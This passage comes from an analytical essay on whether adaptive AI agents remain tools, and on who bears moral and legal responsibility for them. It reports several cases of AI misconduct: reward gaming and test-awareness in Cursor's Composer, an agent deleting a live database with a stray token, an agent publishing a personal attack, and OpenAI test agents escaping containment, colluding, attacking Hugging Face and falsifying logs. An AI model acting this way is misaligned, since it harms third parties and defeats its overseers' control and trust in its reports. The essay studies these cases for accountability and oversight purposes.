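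Composer also learned to game its rewards in two ways. One involved the calls it often had to make to other software, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

The other trick was harder to recognize because it looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user a question. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but this incentive would have pushed the model to make fewer and fewer edits. Cursor sensibly tested each version before release, but Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching this problem. Cursor then changed the reward.

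More companies may follow Cursor's example, because some researchers regard freezing a model as a defect. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system should keep learning if its world is too complicated to master in advance and it still gets feedback on how well it performs. They exempt systems such as a checkers program that has already solved the game. One of their examples is Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with passengers began learning from live results in 2021 and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Another is Cursor's older code-completion system, Tab, whose retraining cycles took only 1.5 to 2 hours. After retraining, Tab showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If these results are typical, companies will have a commercial reason to keep changing their systems, even though people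 expect a tool to stay the same.

### Can an instrument drift?

The fixed-weights argument does not cover Composer, but its defenders can still apply it to the memory experiments. They can say that the model never changed and that people chose how the software would store and retrieve notes, so the system remained a tool.

The experiments support part of this reply. Memory design made a large difference to the results, and people chose the design. A company worried about old information could choose a design that favours recent messages, and accept that the assistant will forget more. Mao and colleagues also reduced failures with a single instruction. But people don't choose each note, and the agents in that study often gave a user's opinion an authority that neither the user nor the developer had intended. So people have ways to control a changing installation, but that doesn't mean the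 installation stays the same.

A defender might then drop the second claim, since many instruments change with use. A laboratory balance drifts, but people still call it an instrument. A technician checks its reading against a known weight and adjusts it. Al-Tawaha's fixed probes could similarly show whether an assistant has changed.

This is probably the defender's best answer. But a balance should give everyone the same reading, whereas customers buy an assistant with memory partly so that it will treat them differently. A private preference should sometimes affect a task that seems unrelated. Dabas and colleagues give the example of a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which matters for planning meals because it implies that the user is vegetarian.

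The researchers tested a filter that used a separate model to remove irrelevant notes. It removed every biased note from their 105 scenarios, where the private notes clearly had nothing to do with the work. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant notes and let through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced its share of degraded settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral notes. A technician can recalibrate a balance because the correct reading is known, but for an assistant someone has to decide case by case which differences the customer would want.

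### What a snapshot test covers

A snapshot test at release covers different amounts of the model, the product and the installation:

| | What it includes | What changes it | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture and weights | Retraining, usually months apart but sometimes within hours | That version of the weights, in the conditions tested |
| Product | Model, harness, standing instructions and default settings | The company's updates | A new customer's copy, until the next update |
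| Installation | One customer's copy, with its notes, files and permissions | Use by the customer, messages from outsiders and the agent's own notes | Its condition before the customer starts using it |

A good result for a model doesn't automatically carry over to a product. In tests by Mao and colleagues, GLM-5.1 had a failure rate of 69.6 per cent in the Hermes-Agent harness and 20.7 per cent in the OpenClaw harness, while MiniMax-M2.7 had a failure rate of 37.5 per cent in Hermes-Agent and 76.2 per cent in OpenClaw. The safer harness was different for each model, and testing the model alone could not have identified it.

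A product's name is also a poor guide to whether the system has changed. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and on 30 November the app became Grok Build. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the company rewrote the interface but kept the harness, and customers can run models from several companies in it. Anyone checking whether an old test still applies would need to know the model version, the harness version and the settings.

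Frequent retraining can also make a test out of date before it is finished. If an outside laboratory took a week to test a model that its maker replaced every five hours, its report would describe a version more than 30 releases old. Even a quick test may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation.

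A tester can use the methods from the memory experiments on an individual installation. The owner of the email assistant could run a fixed set of invitations through a copy of it every month, once with its notes and once without, and look at any it handled differently. If the set had included an invitation from a supplier with a past dispute, such as Northfield, that invitation would probably have been among them. A company with a million customers can't examine every installation this way, and many customers wouldn't want it to read their notes. It could instead test its product with a range of invented histories, including long ones and ones with outdated facts.

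A company could also check the notes when the software retrieves them, before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it caught 97 per cent of the memory-induced violations in the medical practice and 98 per cent in the registrar's office. It also raised many false alarms, and it was trained to predict the labels of the same judge, which had been wrong in about half the cases it labelled as memory-induced violations. After each alarm the software has to drop the suspect notes, answer without any memory or pass the matter on for checking, so customers will lose much of the benefit of having a memory if the monitor raises too many alarms.

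## Do AI systems do things that nobody directed?

An AI system could change every day and still do only what people told it to do. Whether it does is a question about the third and fourth claims in the word "tool": that the purpose comes from the user, and that the effects trace back to somebody's act. People who argue over these claims often say that somebody did or didn't "direct" an agent. The word has at least three senses:

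1. A person set the goal.
2. A person chose the means.
3. A person granted the access.

Suppose the owner of the email assistant tells it to keep the mornings free, and it falsely tells a client that the owner is in hospital. The owner set the goal and let the assistant send email, but didn't choose the lie. Two observers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the owner directed the message or nobody did.

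### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database in April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it had a problem with a credential. It found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the backups were stored close enough to be lost with it. The deletion took about nine seconds and went ahead without a request for human confirmation.

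A person had given the agent its work, but nobody chose the means it used, and the company's written safety rules prohibited them. Brinsa, a consultant, thinks access matters more than instructions, and says the agent never went beyond the access it already had. The agent did have access in the sense that the token worked, but that doesn't mean anyone intended to allow what it did, just as leaving a key under the doormat doesn't invite people into the house. The third sense of "directed" covers both deliberate permission and oversights like this one, but only deliberate permission is much like directing.

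Describing the agent as a tool works well for most of the fixes. An access token that couldn't delete live data would have prevented the loss however the agent behaved, and a confirmation step might have too. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the loss minor. Brinsa divides such choices among three parties. The developer decides whether an agent asks for confirmation, the company that deploys it supplies the credentials, and the user makes the request.

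None of this explains why a written prohibition failed. The agent later wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can generate a plausible explanation of a transcript whether or not it is true. PocketOS can withdraw the token, but Cursor's other customers still need to know why the agent looked for another credential when it could have stopped and asked.

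### An agent told not to ask

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, because Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and he had written up this task for beginners. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him by name.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered whether a person had told the agent to retaliate or the attack had grown out of its personality file, a document of standing instructions that both the person and the agent could edit. In a later post, he added activity records showing that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack 8 hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The records do show that nobody had to prompt every step, but a person could still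 have ordered the attack in a single message.

The operator then came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) preserves part of the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. The operator had a reason to deny this, but Shambaugh believes the denial, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

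If the statement is true, the operator set the goal, provided the accounts and the blog, and deliberately let the agent decide how to pursue the goal. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, written rules prohibited what the agent did. The operator also kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Those six days are easy to overlook in headlines about a rogue agent, and people who insist that the agent was a tool are right to bring them up.

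The cause is harder to establish. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which comes with a standard personality file that encourages an agent to have opinions. The file the operator published included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to update the file as the agent learned. It also described the agent as a scientific programming god. At some point the text had become more combative, but the published copy doesn't show whether the operator or the agent changed it. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which might have shown who did.

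Shambaugh thinks the answer matters little because harassment becomes easy either way. That is probably right for the victim, but the fix depends on the answer. If the operator ordered the attack, someone has to stop the operator. If the operator only wrote a belligerent file, a milder one might be enough. But if the agent wrote the belligerent lines, it could make a milder file belligerent again, so someone would have to lock the file or review every change. Calling the agent a tool implies that the operator should fix it, but doesn't show which of these fixes would work.

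### Finding a way round

PocketOS's agent worked around an obstacle. A company testing its own agents on real websites might see them do this repeatedly. For example, one agent might invent a customer number to get past a form that requires one, and another might write to the wrong department because the right one has closed its inbox.

The company could cut off internet access during its tests. This fix is consistent with calling the agents tools, since the staff had connected them to real websites and could disconnect them. It works whatever the cause, but only while the connection stays off, and many customers want an agent because it can use websites for them. If the agents tend to treat a restriction as one more problem to solve, they will still have that tendency when they work in customers' accounts. Someone who saw each case as a separate mistake in setting up a tool could fix every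 one without noticing what they had in common.

### What the audit trails show

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped the environment it had built to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has said that audit trails show AI systems carrying out instructions in incidents like this. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports the remark as one about AI companies generally. The fuller quotation in Townhall shows that he was answering a question about an Australian government website, didn't name Hugging Face, and limited his claim to "a lot of these circumstances". A month earlier, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) had warned that agents could now "take dangerous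 actions that no human directed". Neither speaker is neutral, since a regulator needs somebody to hold responsible and a company might prefer an account in which no human gave the order. OpenAI's account does, however, also admit many human failures.

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the original instructions were clear. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in one target program, and was told that it would fail if it used any other approach.

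The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." So people at OpenAI set the goal, but their instructions ruled out the attack, and nobody had granted access to Hugging Face. For this incident, Ferguson's reading holds in only the first of the three senses.

Even the goal had changed by the time of the attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined in. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several:

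| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer, the software that marked the test | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared access or credentials | 66 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, understanding the scorer was the main motive. These figures are rough because METR had no time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of METR's analysis, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

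According to OpenAI, the scorer mattered so much because most of the agents had obtained the right flag by cheating and, after reading a paper about the test, concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. The attack did not serve OpenAI either, which was running the test to learn what its models could do and would have learned less from a faked result. The purpose had started with the user, but by July 11 hundreds of agents were pursuing a version of it that no user wanted.

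Some of the direction came from other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that reasoned that it should not harm real systems. When another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorization and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part. An audit of the first agent would show an instruction followed by an action, as Ferguson says, but the instruction came from another agent.

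METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and that most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. These flaws probably didn't change METR's main findings, but they mean that investigators can't assume an agent's log is complete and accurate.

### Bad management and bad training

Wood, in *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?*, written before METR reported, calls the agent "perfectly obedient" to a flawed objective. That is true only if the objective was to score well by any method. The agents pursued roughly that objective, but it was not the one in their instructions. Wood, a lawyer, is more convincing about supervision, as is Professor David Hoffman. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarize Hoffman's view that this was a failure of governance and not a "rogue AI" moment.

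The chronology supports them. A team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to agents using such a board, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI used software to monitor agents' reasoning elsewhere in the company but did not run it on these tests. It now says that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. The fourth claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, because nobody ordered the damage but many people's decisions and oversights led to it.

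Those decisions explain why nobody stopped the agents. OpenAI attributes the attack itself mainly to training. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their surroundings, and the training process reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI also believes that training some agents to work in teams led others to seek contact where they had no permission. OpenAI then gave the agents tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

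This part of the story relies on OpenAI's own account, because the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* shows that METR had wanted outsiders to examine that question and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

OpenAI has tightened isolation and monitoring, and it is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. When it repeated this kind of test with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This supports the view that AI is a tool, since much of the danger evidently came from how people had set the system up. But some risk remains even after that reduction when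 a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once, and nobody who thought of those agents as simple tools would have looked for its source in their training.

### Cheating that spreads

The agent that received the "GO" message had an instruction from somebody, but other agents may have joined the attack because of another agent's example. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that the share taking part rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent reported a breakthrough. Only a quarter of the agents whose motives METR labelled were carrying out an assignment. The rise doesn't prove that the agents copied one another, because the breakthrough also gave each of them a better reason to join.

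Cheating could spread through an ordinary network of agents if they copied one another. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose work it can see. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of agents cheat when no neighbour does, and 44 per cent cheat when at least one neighbour does.

A tester who examined one agent at a time would miss nearly all of this. If s is the share of agents with a cheating neighbour, then:

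share of agents that cheat = 0.02 × (1 − s) + 0.44 × s

In a test of a lone agent, s is zero. Repeating the test wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't for an agent with an empty memory, because the thing that changes the agent's behaviour is missing.

Suppose also that each agent has four neighbours, which cheat independently of one another. At first 2 per cent of agents cheat, so about 8 per cent have at least one cheating neighbour. Putting 0.08 into the formula gives about 5 per cent cheating in the next round. More agents then have a cheating neighbour, so the share rises to 10 per cent, then 17, and eventually levels off near 38. Real networks will differ, but in this example each agent would rarely have cheated when tested alone.

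People still make the important choices about such a network: how many agents to connect, what each can read of the others' work, and whether anyone checks the results. The tool description directs attention to those choices, but it also suggests that a fault is confined to one tool and that replacing the tool removes it. Agents can copy faults from each other, so if an engineer removes the first agent that cheated, the ones that copied it may keep cheating in their next task. To find them, the engineer would need a record of what each agent had seen the others do. To catch the problem before release, testers would have to run agents together, include one that cheats, and watch how far the cheating spreads.

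## Can someone still be morally responsible for what an AI system does?

The last of the five claims in the word "tool" is that a person answers for its effects. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this stops being true of machines that keep learning after people start to use them. His argument runs roughly as follows, though he leaves the fourth step implicit:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge of what was happening and enough control over it.
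2. Nobody has enough knowledge of, or control over, the particular actions of a machine that learns in use.
3. So nobody is morally responsible for the harm those actions cause.
4. Somebody ought to be.

Without the fourth step, there would be an accident but no responsibility gap. Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society should bear the cost.

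Matthias says that a manufacturer ordinarily hands over control of a machine by describing in the operating manual what it will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. A manufacturer cannot describe in advance what a machine that changes its own rules will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's performance will improve over time, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

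Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose one of them bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong target, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths, so armies should not use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thought society would not give up learning machines and would have to deal with the gap.

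Matthias's second step only partly fits today's agents. He worried about neural networks that keep changing while in use, and much less about programs that store their knowledge as explicit symbols, because people can inspect and correct those. In most agents only the notes change, not the model's weights, so someone could read a troublesome note before it does any harm, even if they can't predict everything the model will do with it. The argument is stronger for Cursor's Composer, which got new weights every five hours.

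### Four kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "responsibility" can mean at least four things, and that Matthias discusses only the first:

- **Culpability** is being open to blame for wrongdoing. AI can give people a legitimate excuse, for example when nobody could have predicted a car crash.
- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to others. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient.
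- **Public accountability** is the duty of officials to explain themselves to the public. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and private contractors, whom citizens can't easily question.
- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. Engineers may not realize that they have this duty, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

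Large bureaucracies had responsibility gaps long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to blame any one of them. The gap in active responsibility also differs from the gap Matthias describes, because engineers who neglect a duty to prevent harm still have that duty. Finding many such engineers would be a reason to blame people more.

### Which step is wrong?

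One reply to Matthias rejects the second step on the grounds that someone may have had knowledge and control earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but could control whether to drink before driving. Similarly, a company could be to blame for releasing an agent it knew was unpredictable.

Matthias anticipated this. In a footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. In another he says that statistics don't help, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors. That argument sets the standard for foresight too high. Not knowing whom the bricks will hit doesn't excuse someone who drops them off a roof.

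But releasing an unpredictable system is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable. Matthias also describes a system that checks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and that errs on the side of false alarms. Using it could be the right decision even though it will frighten some healthy patients. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be culpable in cases like this. They compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge after everyone took reasonable precautions, and think such failures can be acceptable if the risk to each person is as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, whereas people disagree about what the standards for AI should be.

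Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the third and fourth steps are never true together. Some harms are blameless, and nobody ought to be blamed for those. When blame is appropriate, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine's level of risk is morally unacceptable. This shifts attention from finding a culprit to making the machine safer. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

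Peter Königs questions exactly when the gaps in the second step are supposed to occur, but he mainly disputes the fourth step. He doesn't think people should worry much even if nobody is responsible for some harms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give reasons to worry: people who can escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. Königs has a good answer if other arrangements can supply the incentives and the compensation, though whether the law does so is a separate question. A company can clearly pay for damage and repair its product without anyone deserving blame.

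Daniel Tigard objects to the first step. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* he argues that responsibility is a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of technology. People hold one another responsible by asking for reasons, demanding changes or imposing penalties, among other ways, and one may be appropriate when another is not. This fairly describes how people behave after an accident. But the more flexible responsibility becomes, the less it may offer the victim, because a machine can sensibly be retrained after a mistake but can't regret it.

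Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, also rejects the first step, at least for one kind of responsibility. He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to walk away and say the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask what happened, and he owes them an answer. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". It applies to anyone who causes or helps cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against, whether or not they were at fault.

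When AI causes harm, this condition may cover engineers, testers, regulators, executives and users, so Kiener thinks the problem is too much responsibility rather than too little. Victims can't question everyone, and it would be unfair to pick someone arbitrarily. One solution is for a suitable person to volunteer. Kiener had already argued that people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI by declaring that they do, but critics objected that a declaration can't create responsibility where none existed. His newer account avoids this objection because the volunteer was already answerable and only agrees to be the one who answers.

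If blame requires fault, people can't come to deserve it just by agreeing to accept it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, but a commander who did nothing wrong still wouldn't deserve it. A company could also abuse the idea by paying someone with no power over its product to apologize for it.

### The cleaner and the missing £40

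These replies are easier to compare in a single case. Suppose Ruth buys an agent to handle her household's messages, shopping and appointments. A developer made the model and the memory software, and another company sells the agent and chooses its settings. In January, £40 goes missing from the kitchen. Ruth tells the agent that the cleaner may have taken it and asks for a reminder to lock up her cash. The software saves the note "Cleaner took £40." A week later Ruth finds the money in a coat pocket but doesn't think to tell the agent.

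In July a neighbour writes to ask whether Ruth would recommend the cleaner. The agent, which the company has set to answer routine messages without approval, replies that Ruth can't recommend the cleaner because she stole from the house. The neighbour tells other people, and the cleaner loses three clients before Ruth finds out.

Nobody knew that the agent was going to send this message. But each party knew something, and each could have done something about it.

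The **developer** had never heard of Ruth or her cleaner, but it knew that its software shortened remarks, and researchers such as Mao and colleagues had shown that agents often record a user's opinion as a settled fact. It could therefore have foreseen that a suspicion would sometimes turn into an accusation. Keeping the words "may have", along with the date and source, would have made this kind of mistake less likely.

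The company knew that the agent would hear months of private conversation and then write to outsiders without anyone checking its messages. It could easily have foreseen that a remark about a cleaner, a teacher or a mother-in-law would reach the wrong person. It could have required approval for any message containing something damaging about a named person, with little inconvenience to its customers. On these facts, the company seems most to blame, because it was in the best position to see the danger and could easily have reduced it.

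**Ruth** was the only one who knew the accusation was false, but she didn't know the agent had stored it. Whether she should have known depends largely on what the company told her. She was somewhat careless if the agent explained during setup that it remembered remarks about people and might use them in replies, but probably not if that explanation was on page 30 of the terms and conditions.

Either way, the cleaner can fairly demand an explanation from Ruth. On Kiener's view, Ruth is answerable because her remark contributed to the harm and an employer has a duty to guard against false accusations of this kind. She is also the best person to put things right, since she can tell the neighbours she found the money.

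### Changing one fact at a time

The answer moves when a single detail of the story changes:

| Change | Developer | Company | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory is off, and the model invents the theft | More to blame, if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem | Still to blame for letting the agent send such messages unchecked | Not to blame, since her remark played no part |
| Ruth has to approve the message, and reads it first | Less to blame | Much less to blame, since it gave her a real chance to stop the message | Mostly to blame, since she knew the accusation was false |
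| Ruth has to approve 60 messages a day, and approves this one unread | About the same | Still largely to blame, if it knew that customers did this | Partly to blame |
| Another customer reported a similar message in May | More to blame, if it heard about the report | Much more to blame, since it had two months to act | About the same |
| Everyone took reasonable care | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame, but still owes the cleaner an explanation |

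Turning memory on weakens the company's excuse that its tests were clean. It could reasonably rely on such tests for an agent without memory, but it knows that Ruth's agent in July will differ from the one it tested. Matthias treats this unpredictability as a reason to excuse people, but a company that knows about it in advance has a reason to take more care, for example by testing with long histories or limiting what the agent can send.

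Approval moves responsibility towards Ruth only if she has a realistic chance to read what she approves. Software teams face the same problem when agents write large amounts of code. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) review 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and ask whether approving a large batch of code counts as meaningful control. They advise teams to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, keep batches small enough to review, and record who approved what. Ruth would have more control if the agent asked her about two sensitive messages a day instead of all 60.

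Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame in the last row, but he would have to show that this case is worse than the case of his rover in the sandstorm. The cleaner still needs an explanation, a correction and perhaps some money, and none of these requires finding someone to blame.

### Can people divide responsibility into shares?

With three parties involved, it is tempting to give each a percentage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to do this. They start with how much each party's decisions raised the chance of the harm:

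contribution = chance of harm as things happened − chance of harm without that party's decisions

Suppose that when the neighbour wrote, there was an 80 per cent chance that the agent would accuse the cleaner. The chance would have been 20 per cent if the software had kept the words "may have", 10 per cent if the company had required approval, and 5 per cent if Ruth had corrected the note. The developer's contribution is then 60 percentage points, the company's 70 and Ruth's 75.

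These add up to 205, far more than the original 80, because each party could have prevented most of the danger alone. Ruth's figure is also the highest, although she may be the least to blame. Hu and colleagues deal with this by giving a share only to parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They also assign a remainder to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies, and scale the parties' shares so that everything adds up to one.

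Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. That idea could be useful for dividing a bill, but it is a poor guide to moral responsibility. If the company was reckless, it doesn't become less reckless because Ruth was careless too.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves that responsibility for a harm sometimes cannot be divided both fairly and completely. The theorem covers groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop and the agents' autonomy is above a certain threshold. In these groups, no division can meet four requirements at once: people bear responsibility only for harm they helped to cause, nobody's share exceeds what they could have predicted, at least one party has a substantial share, and the shares account for the whole harm.

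In a simplified example of how the requirements can conflict, three parties could each have predicted at most a quarter of what happened, so their shares of responsibility can't add up to more than three quarters. The missing quarter is a problem only if someone must be responsible for every part of every harm, and the example of the rover in the sandstorm suggests that nobody has to be. The theorem is a good reason to stop looking for a complete division of responsibility, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

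### Responsibility before and after the act

Even if Ruth approved every message, she could miss a harm that built up slowly, because she couldn't see it in any single message. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting. But over a week most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, even though the head of the group cares a great deal about supervising them.

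Baum and colleagues therefore place much of the user's responsibility before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the user should set the agent's purposes and limits, the values it should consider and the situations in which it must ask. Afterwards, the user should inspect what it did and revise those terms. The user is at fault for setting careless terms or neglecting the inspection. The provider is accountable if the terms were good but the software didn't follow them.

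Autonomy shifts responsibility from sending a message to deciding what the agent may send. Persistence extends responsibility over time, because a note that was harmless in January may need correcting in July. It also spreads responsibility among the user, the company and the developer, who all affect what the agent remembers. When a system adapts, who is responsible depends on where the change happens. Ruth can correct a note if the company lets her see it, but only a company that retrains a model can test the new weights before her agent uses them. None of these properties removes responsibility. They can produce harms for which nobody deserves blame, but only if everyone took reasonable care, which includes continuing to check a system that changes every day.

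That is a lot to ask of a household. Baum and colleagues admit that their approach will fail if users have no support, and that written rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. They also conclude that people who can't properly oversee a high-risk agent should put off using it. Nobody can reasonably expect Ruth to read 900 notes a month, so the company that sells her the agent has to do most of the checking itself or restrict what the agent can do without her.

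## How the law treats AI as an instrument, and where that strains

Ruth's cleaner has lost three clients over the message and may want compensation. Courts often order people to pay for harm without deciding that they behaved badly, so a victim can be compensated even if the philosophical question of who, if anyone, deserves blame remains open. Courts do need a person or company to hold liable, because nobody can sue an AI agent. American lawyers usually start by treating software as an instrument of whoever uses it.

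### Software as its user's instrument

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes American law on people who act for others. Courts often follow it, although it doesn't bind them. Under comment e to section 1.04, a computer program is an instrumentality of its user and can't be a legal agent. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a legal agent has to be a person, able to hold rights and owe duties. DeMott puts a program in the same category as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user under agency law are the same as if any other machine had malfunctioned.

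This rule was never limited to passive programs. DeMott points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without anyone reviewing it. But the official commentary describes such a program as the tool of the person who uses it. Lawyers were therefore using the word "tool" for programs that acted unprompted well before AI email assistants existed.

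Calling the program an employee instead of an instrument could help companies, because an employer usually doesn't have to pay for harm that an employee causes on a "frolic", the legal term for going off on business of one's own. In DeMott's view, a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, so its user can't use that defense.

The instrument rule treats the program's output as the user's own, but it doesn't make the user liable for everything the program does. The rule may be enough to decide a contract dispute, but in other cases the claimant usually has to prove something more, such as carelessness.

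In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot gave the wrong answer, that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It then found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

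The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked. Desai and Riedl discuss the case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) and note that many chatbots match keywords to templates and can also give wrong answers.

California adopted a similar idea in AB 316, a statute its governor signed in October 2025. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in an analysis published on Mondaq that this rule is narrow, because defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that the claimant was partly at fault. If Ruth's cleaner sued in California, the company that sold the agent couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent wrote the message on its own. It could argue that nobody would expect a remark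 about missing cash to reach a neighbour, though the research on how agents record users' opinions would make that hard to believe.

### Products that change after sale

A typewriter with a faulty key probably had the fault, or the weakness that led to it, when it left the factory, but an AI assistant may be safe when it is sold and harmful six months later because of what it has stored. European law explicitly addresses this possibility.

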